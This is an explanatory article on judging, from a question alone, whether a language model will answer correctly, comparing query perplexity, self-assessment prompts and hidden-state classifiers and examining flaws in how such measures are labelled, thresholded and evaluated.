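# Perplexity and self-assessment prompts as measures of a language model's uncertainty on unseen queries, compared with hidden-state methods

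## Judging a question before answering it

Query-level uncertainty estimation means judging from a question alone whether a language model will answer it correctly. Because this happens before the model writes anything, a system can use it as a filter that takes little compute, sending easy questions straight to the model and treating the others with more care. Researchers measure how predictable the question's wording is to the model, ask the model whether it can answer, or read the model's internal numbers as it processes the question. The first two methods are the usual baselines. In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that a classifier on the internal numbers beat both across 15 kinds of text-generation task. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The size and source of that advantage are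 less clear than the main result suggests.

### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "What is the capital of France?" is about seven tokens, six for the words and one for the question mark. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for each token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and all the tokens before it. These new vectors are the hidden states. A query of N tokens in a model with L layers produces N × L of them.

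Information flows only from left to right, so the hidden state for "capital" contains no information about "France", which comes later. The hidden states of the last token can carry information about the whole question, so hidden-state methods usually start there.

To predict what comes next, the model takes the last token's hidden state at the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix that gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

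$$P(\text{next token} = v \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W h_N^{(L)}\right)_v$$

Here the x's are the tokens of the query, h is the hidden state, W is the matrix and v is any token in the vocabulary. After the question about France, a good model puts much of the probability on "Paris" and some on "The", which could begin "The capital of France is Paris". The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

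*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats a peaked distribution as a sign of low uncertainty about the next token and a flat one as a sign of high uncertainty. But a model can be uncertain about the next token without being uncertain about the answer, as when "Paris" and "The" are both likely because they begin two phrasings of the same fact.

The same computation also gives a probability for each token of the question. After processing "What is the capital of", the model has assigned some probability to "France" as the next word. Query perplexity uses these probabilities.

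### Hallucination

This procedure does not check whether the likely continuation is true. A hallucination is a fluent answer that is false or unsupported, such as "The capital of France is Lyon." Ji and colleagues define it as plausible-sounding output that is unfaithful or nonsensical. They trace it both to gaps in the training data and to faults in the model, so a question on a topic the training data covers can still produce one.

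A response can be true but unsupported. Suppose a user pastes in an article about French cheese, tells the model to answer only from the article, and asks for the capital of France. "Paris" is true, but the article does not support it. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, call this an intrinsic hallucination, a response that the material supplied with the query does not support. An extrinsic hallucination lacks support in what the model should have seen during training. Both differ from factual error, which is a response that doesn't match the world. The difference rarely matters for a short factual question with no attached text, and researchers simply check whether the answer is correct. It matters a good deal for summaries, where a sentence can be accurate without support from the source text.

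### Uncertainty about the question and about the answer

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes query-level uncertainty, U(x), which depends only on the query x, from answer-level uncertainty, U(x, y), which also depends on a particular answer y. An answer-level measure scores an answer the model has already written, so it can give "Lyon" a poor score and "Paris" a good one for the same question. A query-level measure has to give the question a single score before the model writes any answer.

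That number should predict whether a query is answerable, which Chen and colleagues define as the model getting it right under greedy decoding. This rule gives every query a clear yes-or-no label that anyone can reproduce, but the label is coarse. A query gets the same label whether the model gives "Paris" 51% of the probability or 99%, and a query the model would get right only on a second try is labeled unanswerable. Chen and colleagues present the rule as a heuristic for this reason.

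Papers use the term "query-level" uncertainty in different senses. Chen and colleagues use it for an estimate that must be made before the model generates any answer. Agnimo and colleagues use it for a property of the whole distribution of possible answers, which many of their methods estimate by generating several answers and comparing them.

Confidence is narrower than uncertainty. For the question about France, uncertainty in the strict sense depends on how the model spreads its probability over all the plausible answers, such as Paris, Toulouse and Lyon. Confidence is the probability of one answer, such as "Paris", given the question. Before generation there is no list of candidate answers, so Chen and colleagues treat the two words as opposites, with high confidence meaning low uncertainty. Most work on query-level measures can do the same with little loss of precision.

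The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters more in practice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A model trained on little text about France may not have the capital stored in its parameters, and more training data or a retrieved document would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has one answer for the country and another for the American state, and a model with both facts stored still cannot determine which one the user wants. A clarifying question helps in this case, but more training does not.

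Query-level methods mostly aim to measure epistemic uncertainty. Chen and colleagues test theirs on factual and mathematical questions with clear-cut answers and treat the remaining ambiguity as negligible, which is reasonable for curated benchmarks but less so for what people type into a chat window. Ou and colleagues consider the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty too crude for language models, because the two kinds mix in the next-token probabilities and carry over from one generated token to the next, which makes them hard to separate afterwards. They propose instead to locate uncertainty at four points in the process: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding. Their scheme is better for diagnosing a system, but the older terms remain useful because nobody can tell from a low score alone whether the system should look something up or ask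 the user what they meant.

A low-uncertainty answer can also be wrong. If the training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model will give the misconception a high probability. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty measures on four benchmarks and found that the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The study used three old, small models (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2) because one benchmark depends on human annotations of their responses. The exact figures may not carry over to current models, but any model can be confident and wrong. Nearly all of the measures were computed from a finished answer, so a measure taken before generation has less information to use.

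### What an early judgement is good for

The main use of a query-level score is to decide how much effort to spend on a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. This search is essential for a question about last week's election result but wastes time on one about the capital of France. If the score is above a threshold, the model answers from its own parameters; if it is below, the system runs the search. The system can use the same rule to pass a hard question from a small model to a larger one (a cascade) or to start longer reasoning. Where a wrong answer would do harm, as in medicine, the system can abstain when the score is low.

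Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence, a score that averages a model's internal yes-or-no self-assessment over layers and tokens, to decide when a model needs help with a question. They tested it on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. In one test the model answered trivia questions either alone or with web search results, and in the other it either answered or deferred to Llama 3.1 8B. In both tests they found confidence thresholds that let the system skip some of the searches or calls to the larger model without losing accuracy. A higher threshold stops the model from answering alone some questions that it would get wrong, but it also triggers unnecessary searches.

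Judging a question before answering it saves computation because a model processes the question in one pass through its layers but needs another pass for every token of the answer. Ji and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds per estimate for their hidden-state classifier, against 3.37 seconds to generate a response of at most 50 tokens. Many answer-level measures take far more computation than a single response because they compare several sampled answers.

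Judging a question before answering it is faster but less accurate than using the best answer-level measure. Chen and colleagues compared Internal Confidence with eight answer-level measures on Qwen2.5 14B, using AUROC, the probability that a measure gives a random answerable question a better score than a random unanswerable one (50% is chance). On trivia questions, Internal Confidence took 0.2 seconds and reached 71.9%, while the best answer-level measure took 12.4 seconds and reached 78.1%. On grade-school maths problems, which have longer answers, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds and reached 66.8%, compared with 25.1 seconds and 68.5% for the best answer-level measure. The accuracy gap was widest on science questions, at 62.6% against 71.5%.

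Judging a question early is therefore worthwhile when it can prevent a long answer or a resource-intensive search, because it takes a fraction of a second, even though it scores somewhat worse. If the system is going to generate the answer anyway, the judgement can wait until afterwards. One answer-level measure, the probability the model gave to its own answer, took only 2.5 seconds on the trivia questions and scored 76.9%.

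### Who can use which measure

Query perplexity measures how improbable the question's tokens are under the model, on the theory that unfamiliar wording indicates an unfamiliar topic. Self-assessment prompts ask the model whether it can answer the question, with or without a few worked examples, and its "yes" or "no" serves as the estimate. Hidden-state methods estimate uncertainty from the vectors that the model computes for the question, using either a probe (a small classifier trained on past successes and failures) or a fixed formula such as Internal Confidence.

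These methods need very different access to the model. A black-box method uses only the generated text, while a white-box method needs token probabilities, hidden states or parameters. A self-assessment prompt can be used either way. Reading the model's written "yes" or "no" requires only the text, but P(Yes), the probability of "Yes" rather than "No", is a finer measure and requires token probabilities, which a chat window does not show.

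| Measure | What it reads | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Query perplexity | Probabilities of the question's own tokens | The model's weights, or an interface that scores the input |
| Self-assessment prompt | The written "yes" or "no" | A chat window |
| P(Yes) | Probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token | The model's weights, or an interface that returns probabilities for its output |
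| Probe or Internal Confidence | Hidden states | The model's weights |

A user can run all four on an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen. The commercial interfaces of 2026 offer much less. If they return "logprobs" (the logarithms of token probabilities) at all, they often do so only under certain conditions.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call the Claude models but ignores requests for logprobs. Google seems to have withdrawn logprobs from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why those two models returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". In another thread there, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1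 in Vertex API?*, one user reported losing them on Gemini 2.5 as well.

OpenAI's support for logprobs is more mixed, according to developers who tested it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, they got logprobs from several models between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Other models in the GPT-5 series return an error message that reasoning models do not support logprobs. Requests for more than one candidate token per position failed on some models, which complicates P(Yes) because it compares two candidates. A developer in a second thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, was using logprobs as a rough confidence signal for classification and found that they disappeared when the model had to reply in a fixed data format. *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for OpenAI's most capable model, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" and no way to turn reasoning off. If the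 older restriction still applies, Astra returns no logprobs, but the page does not cover this.

Even when OpenAI's interface returns token probabilities, the field these developers describe covers the text the model writes, while query perplexity needs probabilities for the text the user wrote. An outside developer using these commercial models can therefore always ask for a yes or no and can sometimes compute P(Yes), but has no evident way to get query perplexity or hidden states. The companies can get both because they hold the weights.

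## What makes a query unseen

Researchers call a query "unseen" in three situations. The model's training data may contain neither the question nor a text with its answer. The model may fail to answer the query correctly. Or, if the uncertainty measure was itself trained on examples, the query may differ in kind from those examples, as when a probe fitted on trivia questions is used on legal ones.

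A query may be absent from the model's training data, too hard for the model to answer, or unlike the queries used to fit a classifier. These properties often occur together, but a query can have one without the others. The sum 48,317 + 26,594 probably appears in no training corpus, yet a current model can work out that it is 74,911. The year a village school opened may appear on one web page in the training data, and the model may still be unable to give it. "What is the capital of France?" is common on the web and easy for almost any model, but it is unlike the examples used to fit a classifier on translation requests alone. Ji and colleagues fitted a classifier of that kind and found that it judged question-answering queries correctly 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance.

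Their paper uses "unseen" in two of these senses. Its "unseen" news queries are absent from Llama 2's training data, while "unseen QA" refers to question-answering datasets kept out of the classifier's training. To show that a query is absent from the language model's training data, a researcher needs the corpus or a good argument about what it contains. To show that a query is new to the classifier, the researcher needs only a list of the classifier's training examples. Neither kind of evidence shows that the language model can't answer the query, because that requires grading its answer.

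### The BBC headline experiment

Ji and colleagues tested whether hidden states indicate that a query is absent from the training data. Outsiders cannot search Llama 2's training data, so the researchers sorted queries by date. They treated BBC news from 2020, which the training data very likely included, as "seen" and BBC news from 2024, after the model's release, as "unseen". Both sets came from LatestEval, a benchmark built from time-stamped text to keep test material out of training data. Each query consisted of the prompt "Tell more details about the news:" followed by a headline.

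The researchers matched the two groups on length and subject matter so that a classifier couldn't rely on either to tell them apart. They compared subject matter using sentence embeddings, vectors from a separate small model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They then trained a classifier on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B to distinguish the groups. It reached 80.24% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing when the groups are equal in size. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80.28%, a figure the paper's introduction and conclusion give as the accuracy.

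The paper gives no perplexity or prompt results for this test. It compares those baselines with the classifier only on hallucination risk, across the 15 tasks. This main test was the natural place to try perplexity, because the paper justifies perplexity as an approximate check on whether a query appears in the training corpus. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot show that hidden states detect absent queries better than perplexity does.

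Ji and colleagues describe the dataset as compact but do not give its size, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the 80% figure. The labels record only a date, and nobody graded what Llama 2 wrote about the headlines. A headline's date could easily be a poor guide to how accurately the model writes about it. A model can say many true things about a 2024 headline on a long-running dispute, and it may have nothing accurate to add to a minor local story from 2020.

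### Telling the date from the words alone

A classifier could also score 80% by picking up on words that were more common in 2024 news than in 2020 news. It would then be detecting when the text was written rather than whether the model had seen it in training.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how serious this problem is in membership inference, a neighbouring field concerned with whether a model trained on a particular text. Researchers test a method on members (texts from the training data) and non-members. Ideally they split one collection at random, train on one part and hold back the other. When someone else has already trained the model on web data, researchers usually have to collect the non-members afterwards, often from a later period.

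Das and colleagues tried to separate members from non-members in eight published datasets of this kind without using the model. If the groups differ only in membership, such a "blind" method can do no better than chance. They used three simple techniques. The first extracts the dates mentioned in a text and checks whether they all fall before a threshold. The second is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order. The third searches for words or short strings that are much more common in members than in non-members. They fitted the word-based methods on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest.

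On all eight datasets, a blind method beat the best published attack, even though the attack had access to the model. The scores below are either AUROC or the share of members a method finds while wrongly flagging 1% or 5% of non-members, where chance is 1% or 5% respectively.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using the model | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
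| BookMIA | AUROC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Members found at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

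WikiMIA most closely resembles the BBC experiment. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and its non-members are pages from after the start of 2023. Checking the latest date in each snippet was enough to find 52.3% of the members, and the bag-of-words classifier found nearly all of them.

Narrowing the time gap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One of the arXiv datasets compares papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a string connected with a conference deadline. The blind method still did slightly better than chance.

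Deliberate matching can fail too. LAION-MI, a set of image captions, contains members and non-members selected so that a classifier found them hard to tell apart. But the non-member captions came from translation software whose vocabulary lacked certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, so any caption with one of those was probably a member. The Gutenberg dataset restricts both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910. But the preface that Project Gutenberg adds to each book gave clues to membership, because its format had changed, including the ending of a link from ".htm" to ".html". Without the formatting clues, the blind method still found 16.6% of the members from the text of the books.

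The BBC matching addresses part of this objection. Headlines are short and seldom contain dates. Matching on length removes one obvious clue, and matching on embeddings should prevent the classifier from just learning that 2020 had many stories about Covid. But an embedding summarises a sentence's overall meaning, so two headlines about a British prime minister can have similar embeddings even if one names Boris Johnson and the other Keir Starmer. The hidden states carry information about those names, so a classifier could learn to sort headlines by them whether or not Llama 2 had trained on the stories.

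LAION-MI, however, suggests that good matching can leave only rare clues to membership. Finding 8.9% of the members at a 1% false-alarm rate adds little to accuracy over a whole dataset, and clues that rare could not produce 80% accuracy. It is unclear how well the BBC data was matched, because Ji and colleagues report no figure for it and did not train a classifier on the words alone.

That missing classifier would be easy to run on the same headlines. A score near 50% would make the hidden-state result impressive, while a score near 80% would mean the hidden states had added nothing. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with a newer model whose training data covers both years. A classifier that still separated the headlines could only be detecting the date. Das and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by using models with a random split between training and test data, such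 as those trained on the Pile (a public text corpus with an official test set) or on DataComp-LM. These models would also suit tests of using token probabilities to tell whether a text was in the training data. The BBC result shows that the hidden states for 2020 and 2024 headlines differ, but the reason will remain unknown until someone runs such a control.

### How often a fact has to appear

Even a perfect test for whether a query is absent from the training data would not show whether the model can answer it. A model can fail on a fact that was in its training data, and often does when the fact is rare.

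Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared open models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

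Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the model had answered those poorly even when trained on the full corpus.

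Their counts are rough. In a sample of 300 relevant documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents about a fact may include only three or four that state it. They also discarded questions with no relevant documents, because they thought a count of zero probably came from an error in the counting software. Their results therefore cover rare facts but not facts missing from the training data. Most questions in TriviaQA, a standard benchmark, concerned facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so when a model fails on a TriviaQA question, the answer was probably in its training data.

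Later work has not found a fixed number of mentions after which a model can recall a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tests small models at intervals as they train on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. A model could answer a question correctly at one point and incorrectly after more training, so the study treats recall as a rate that varies with the number of times the model has encountered the fact. In *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing knowledge from training data into models, models also learn and forget facts throughout training, and frequency alone does not determine which ones. When a fact is introduced may also matter.

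Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a curve to recall in 38 models, which they tested on more than 8,900 scholarly references. In simplified form:

$$\text{recall quality} \approx \sigma\left(a \log N + b \log F + c\right)$$

N is the number of parameters, F is how well the training data represents the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, so recall improves gradually as F rises. A larger model can make up for fewer mentions of a topic. N and F together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a single family. Because F describes a whole topic, it cannot distinguish between two facts about that topic.

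The wording of a query also matters, because a fact can be well represented in the training data under one name while the query uses a rare one. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares questions that refer to the same thing by its standard name and by alternative names. Pythia-12B, an open model, was more accurate when the thing was common in the training data, and also when the name used in the question was common.

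A model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training data. The clearest evidence comes from invented facts, which the model cannot have learned earlier. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts in sequence, then testing it on the first nineteen. Although all nineteen had been in the training data, the model answered 2.9% of the questions correctly when its training had repeated the same statement of each fact, and 36.8% when the training examples were varied. Some of the questions required applying or combining facts, which is harder than repeating them, and fine-tuning on facts in sequence differs from ordinary pretraining.

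### Stored but out of reach

For the strongest current models, rare facts may be less of a storage problem than these results imply. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish a fact that a model has not stored from one that it has stored but cannot retrieve. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The training data of the commercial models is secret, so the researchers inferred storage from the models' answers. Each model answered every question eight times, and g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct. For a fact f, they defined:

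$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in E_f \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for all } q \in Q_f$$

The set E contains two prompts that reproduce the original Wikipedia passage up to where the answer appears. If the model can then supply the answer, the fact counts as encoded. The set Q contains four ordinary questions, two in each direction. A question in one direction might be "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and one in the other might be "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

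The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and obscure facts (judged by page views) was much larger in recall than in encoding. It had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

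When they reasoned before answering, models built for reasoning recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Reasoning also produced correct answers for 5–20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the models may have inferred these from other facts, or that they had encoded them and the test failed to detect it. If the models inferred them, these facts resemble the addition problem, where the model derives an answer it never stored.

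The percentages depend on a strict definition of knowing a fact, which requires a model to pass all four questions. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, so the 95–98% would probably be lower for more obscure sources. The results also imply that a model's ability to answer a query can depend on whether reasoning is switched on, so an uncertainty estimator fitted on answers given without reasoning may flag questions that the same model gets right with reasoning.

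Developers can investigate a failure better than outside users can because they can search their own corpus. An outside user sees the same wrong answer whether or not the corpus contains the relevant page. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model with 80 billion parameters, describes how its developers found web pages that would help with benchmark questions the model needed facts to answer, confirmed through training that adding the pages raised the model's scores, and checked whether the pages were already in the corpus. Developers need to collect more data if a page is missing, but if it is already there, the model has to learn more from the data it has.

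### Questions that nobody can answer

Some datasets test self-knowledge with questions that have no definite answer at all. The best known is SelfAware, which Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built from 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. They collected 2,858 candidates from sites such as Quora and kept those that three annotators all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, they found five categories:

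| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely subjective | 27% | Whether one would rather go into space or explore the deep sea |
| No scientific consensus | 25% | Whether we are alone in the universe |
| Philosophical | 23% | How a god could be born from nothing |
| Imagination | 15% | The fastest form of transport in 2050 |
| Too many variables | 10% | How long John's $24 will last if he spends $3 or $5 a week |

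A question can belong in this dataset and still appear in the training data, since Quora text is easy to find on the web. Such a question is beyond everyone, not just the model. In the last example, a model could reasonably reply that the money would last eight weeks or just under five, which is better than refusing.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that SelfAware's labels depend entirely on the question. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable for a one-billion-parameter model, a 70-billion-parameter model and a person, regardless of what each knows. Sorting such questions takes reading comprehension, so a system could do it perfectly without being able to tell whether it knows the capital of France.

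The "answerable" label has the opposite problem, because a model may not know the answer to a question labelled answerable. Yin and colleagues took these questions from three existing datasets and assumed that models could answer them because the information is on Wikipedia. In their tests, GPT-4 correctly answered only 42.64% of the sample it was given. On the main task, recognising unanswerable questions, its F1 score was 75.47%, against 84.93% for two human volunteers. GPT-4 therefore recognised unanswerable questions fairly well but failed on most of the questions that the dataset assumes it can answer. Newer models would presumably answer more of them, but the labels would still not show which ones.

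SelfAware is still used to test refusal. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains models to abstain and ask for clarification, reports only the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, so a model that declined every question would score 100%. This score indicates how willing a model is to guess at unanswerable questions, but a query-level estimator has to predict which ordinary questions a particular model will get wrong.

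Labels for that have to come from the model's own graded answers. These labels solve the problem of fixed labels, but a question's wording can still reveal its label, much as wording revealed the date in the membership datasets. Seo and colleagues predicted the errors of Llama 3 8B using a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and no access to Llama. Its AUROC ranged from 66.7% to 82.6% across five datasets of short factual questions.

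## How an uncertainty measure is tested

Researchers usually test an uncertainty measure in four steps:

1. The model answers every query in a dataset.
2. A grader compares each answer with a reference answer and labels the query answerable or unanswerable for that model.
3. The measure gives each query a score without using the answer.
4. The researchers check how closely the scores match the labels.

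Most problems come from the second step, grading the answers. Having people grade tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so a program usually does it. The measure is then scored on how well it matches the program's labels, even when those labels are wrong.

### Labelling the answers

Chen and colleagues label a query by the model's greedy answer. For trivia and science questions, the answer counts as correct if its Rouge-L score against the reference is above 0.3. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of that sequence by the number of words in the answer gives precision (P), and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives recall (R). The F1 version combines them:

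$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Chen and colleagues do not specify a version, but F1 is the usual choice in this field according to Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. With F1 and a cut-off of 0.3, Rouge-L can go wrong in both directions:

| Reference | Model's answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
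| Paris | Paris | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Correct |
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 1/6 | 1 | 0.29 | Incorrect |
| George W. Bush | George H. W. Bush | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 | Correct |

No cut-off fixes both mistakes, because one high enough to reject the wrong president would also reject almost any right answer that differed from the reference by a word.

Word overlap can't be used to grade answers to grade-school maths problems, so Chen and colleagues had another model, Mistral-Large, judge both the reasoning steps and the final result. If a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning, the label is "unanswerable". This is a sensible test of understanding, but it lowers the score of a measure that correctly predicted the model would reach the right number.

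Grading was harder for Ji and colleagues because their 15 kinds of task include translation, summarisation and dialogue, where many different responses can be good. They combined three automatic graders. An entailment model classifies the response as following from the context or reference, contradicting it, or neither. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the reference. QuestEval uses automatically generated questions to compare the content of the response with the source and the reference.

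| Entailment model | Rouge-L and QuestEval | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Response follows | Both above their medians | Faithful |
| Response contradicts or is neutral | Both below their medians | Hallucinated |
| Any other combination | | None |

Requiring three graders to agree should remove many labelling mistakes. It also removes the borderline responses, which are probably the hardest to predict and which a deployed system can't skip. Every measure is therefore likely to look better than it would on all the queries. The paper does not report how many responses were left unlabelled.

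The medians make the labels partly relative. Half the responses fall below the median Rouge-L score however good they are, so only the entailment model's standard doesn't depend on the quality of the other responses.

All three graders also depend at least partly on a reference answer, which works poorly when there are many good answers. Title generation had the highest hallucination rate of the 15 tasks, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the lack of a single standard answer. Suppose Llama 2 answers "yes" when asked whether it can write a title, then writes a good one that looks nothing like the reference. The title would be labelled a hallucination, so the "yes" would count as wrong even though it was reasonable. A hidden-state classifier trained on the same labels can learn that title requests are usually labelled "hallucinated". The labels could therefore favour the classifier over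 the self-assessment prompts, though nobody has measured by how much.

One of the classifier's published errors shows that labels can be unreliable. Llama 2 answered "ligaments" to a question about the tough, flexible connective tissue that contains collagen, but the reference answer was "cartilage". The classifier's prediction of a faithful answer was arguably better than the label, since ligaments are also tough connective tissue containing collagen. Ji and colleagues did no human evaluation of the labels because of its cost, so the share of such cases is unknown.

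### Fitting a threshold

Accuracy is the share of queries for which the predicted label matches the actual one. Perplexity is a number, so calculating its accuracy requires a threshold that converts it to a label. Ji and colleagues computed the perplexity of every query in their training data, chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy there, and applied it to the test data.

Suppose the training data has six queries:

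| Query perplexity | 8 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

A threshold of 16 predicts that the model will answer the first two queries correctly and the rest incorrectly. This prediction is wrong only for the query with a perplexity of 35, and no other threshold does better. If a test query has a perplexity of 18, the prediction is that the model will answer it incorrectly, because 18 is above the threshold. Choosing the threshold on the test data instead would make the measure look more accurate than it is, because the threshold would fit chance features of that sample.

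Perplexity needs no training, but setting a threshold on it requires labelled examples, as does training the hidden-state classifier. A written "yes" or "no" has no threshold to adjust, so comparing the methods by accuracy puts the zero-shot prompt at a disadvantage. For example, a model might give "Yes" a probability of 95% for questions it can answer and 70% for questions it can't. Its written reply would be "yes" every time, although a threshold of 80% on P(Yes) would separate the two groups perfectly.

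A threshold that works on one set of queries may fail on another. Agnimo and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of 19 uncertainty methods by Bakman and colleagues, who found that most were sensitive to the choice of threshold.

### The constant-predictor check

If perplexity were unrelated to correctness, the best threshold on the training data would usually lie near one end of the range, so nearly every query would get the same prediction. A constant predictor, which gives every query the same label, can seem accurate when one label is much more common than the other.

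Suppose a share p of the queries belongs to the class that the constant predictor always chooses. Its accuracy is p. For that class, precision is p, since a share p of its predictions are right, and recall is 1, since it finds every member. The F1 score for the class is therefore

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

The other class gets an F1 of zero because the predictor never chooses it. Support-weighted F1 averages the two scores in proportion to the size of each class:

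$$F_1^{\text{weighted}} = p \cdot \frac{2p}{1+p} + (1-p) \cdot 0 = \frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

If the model hallucinates on 70% of queries, always predicting "hallucinated" gives these results:

| Metric | Score at p = 0.70 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% |
| F1 for the predicted class | 82.4% |
| Support-weighted F1 | 57.6% |
| Unweighted average F1 | 41.2% |
| AUROC | 50% |

The same useless predictor gets an F1 of 82.4%, 57.6% or 41.2%, depending on the averaging. Ji and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but no AUROC, and they don't explain how they averaged F1. A reader can check such results by taking the reported accuracy as p and comparing 2p²/(1+p) with the reported F1. A close match strongly suggests that the method gave almost every query the same label.

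Real datasets can be much more lopsided than 70 to 30. In one of the benchmarks that Agnimo and colleagues used, the questions are about things that don't exist, and the model should reject the premise. Llama 2 7B failed to reject it for 1,928 of the 2,000 questions. A measure that always predicted failure would be 96.4% accurate on this benchmark and have a support-weighted F1 of 94.6%.

### Ranking the queries

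AUROC avoids both the threshold and the effect of lopsided classes. With c(x) as the confidence score of query x, it is

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(c(x_i) > c(x_j) \mid x_i \text{ answerable},\ x_j \text{ unanswerable}\big)$$

with ties counting half. Suppose two answerable queries score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unanswerable ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four pairs, and the answerable query has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 75%. For a constant predictor every pair is a tie, which gives 50%.

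The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) comes closer to how a system would use the scores. The system rejects the least confident queries first, and the researcher plots the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected. Agnimo and colleagues define the ratio from the areas under three such curves:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{measure}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

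The oracle always rejects the worst answers first. A PRR of 1 means the measure matches the oracle, 0 means it does no better than rejecting queries at random, and a negative value means it does worse than random. Errors on the queries ranked most certain count most in this version, because those queries stay in the average until nearly all the others have been rejected.

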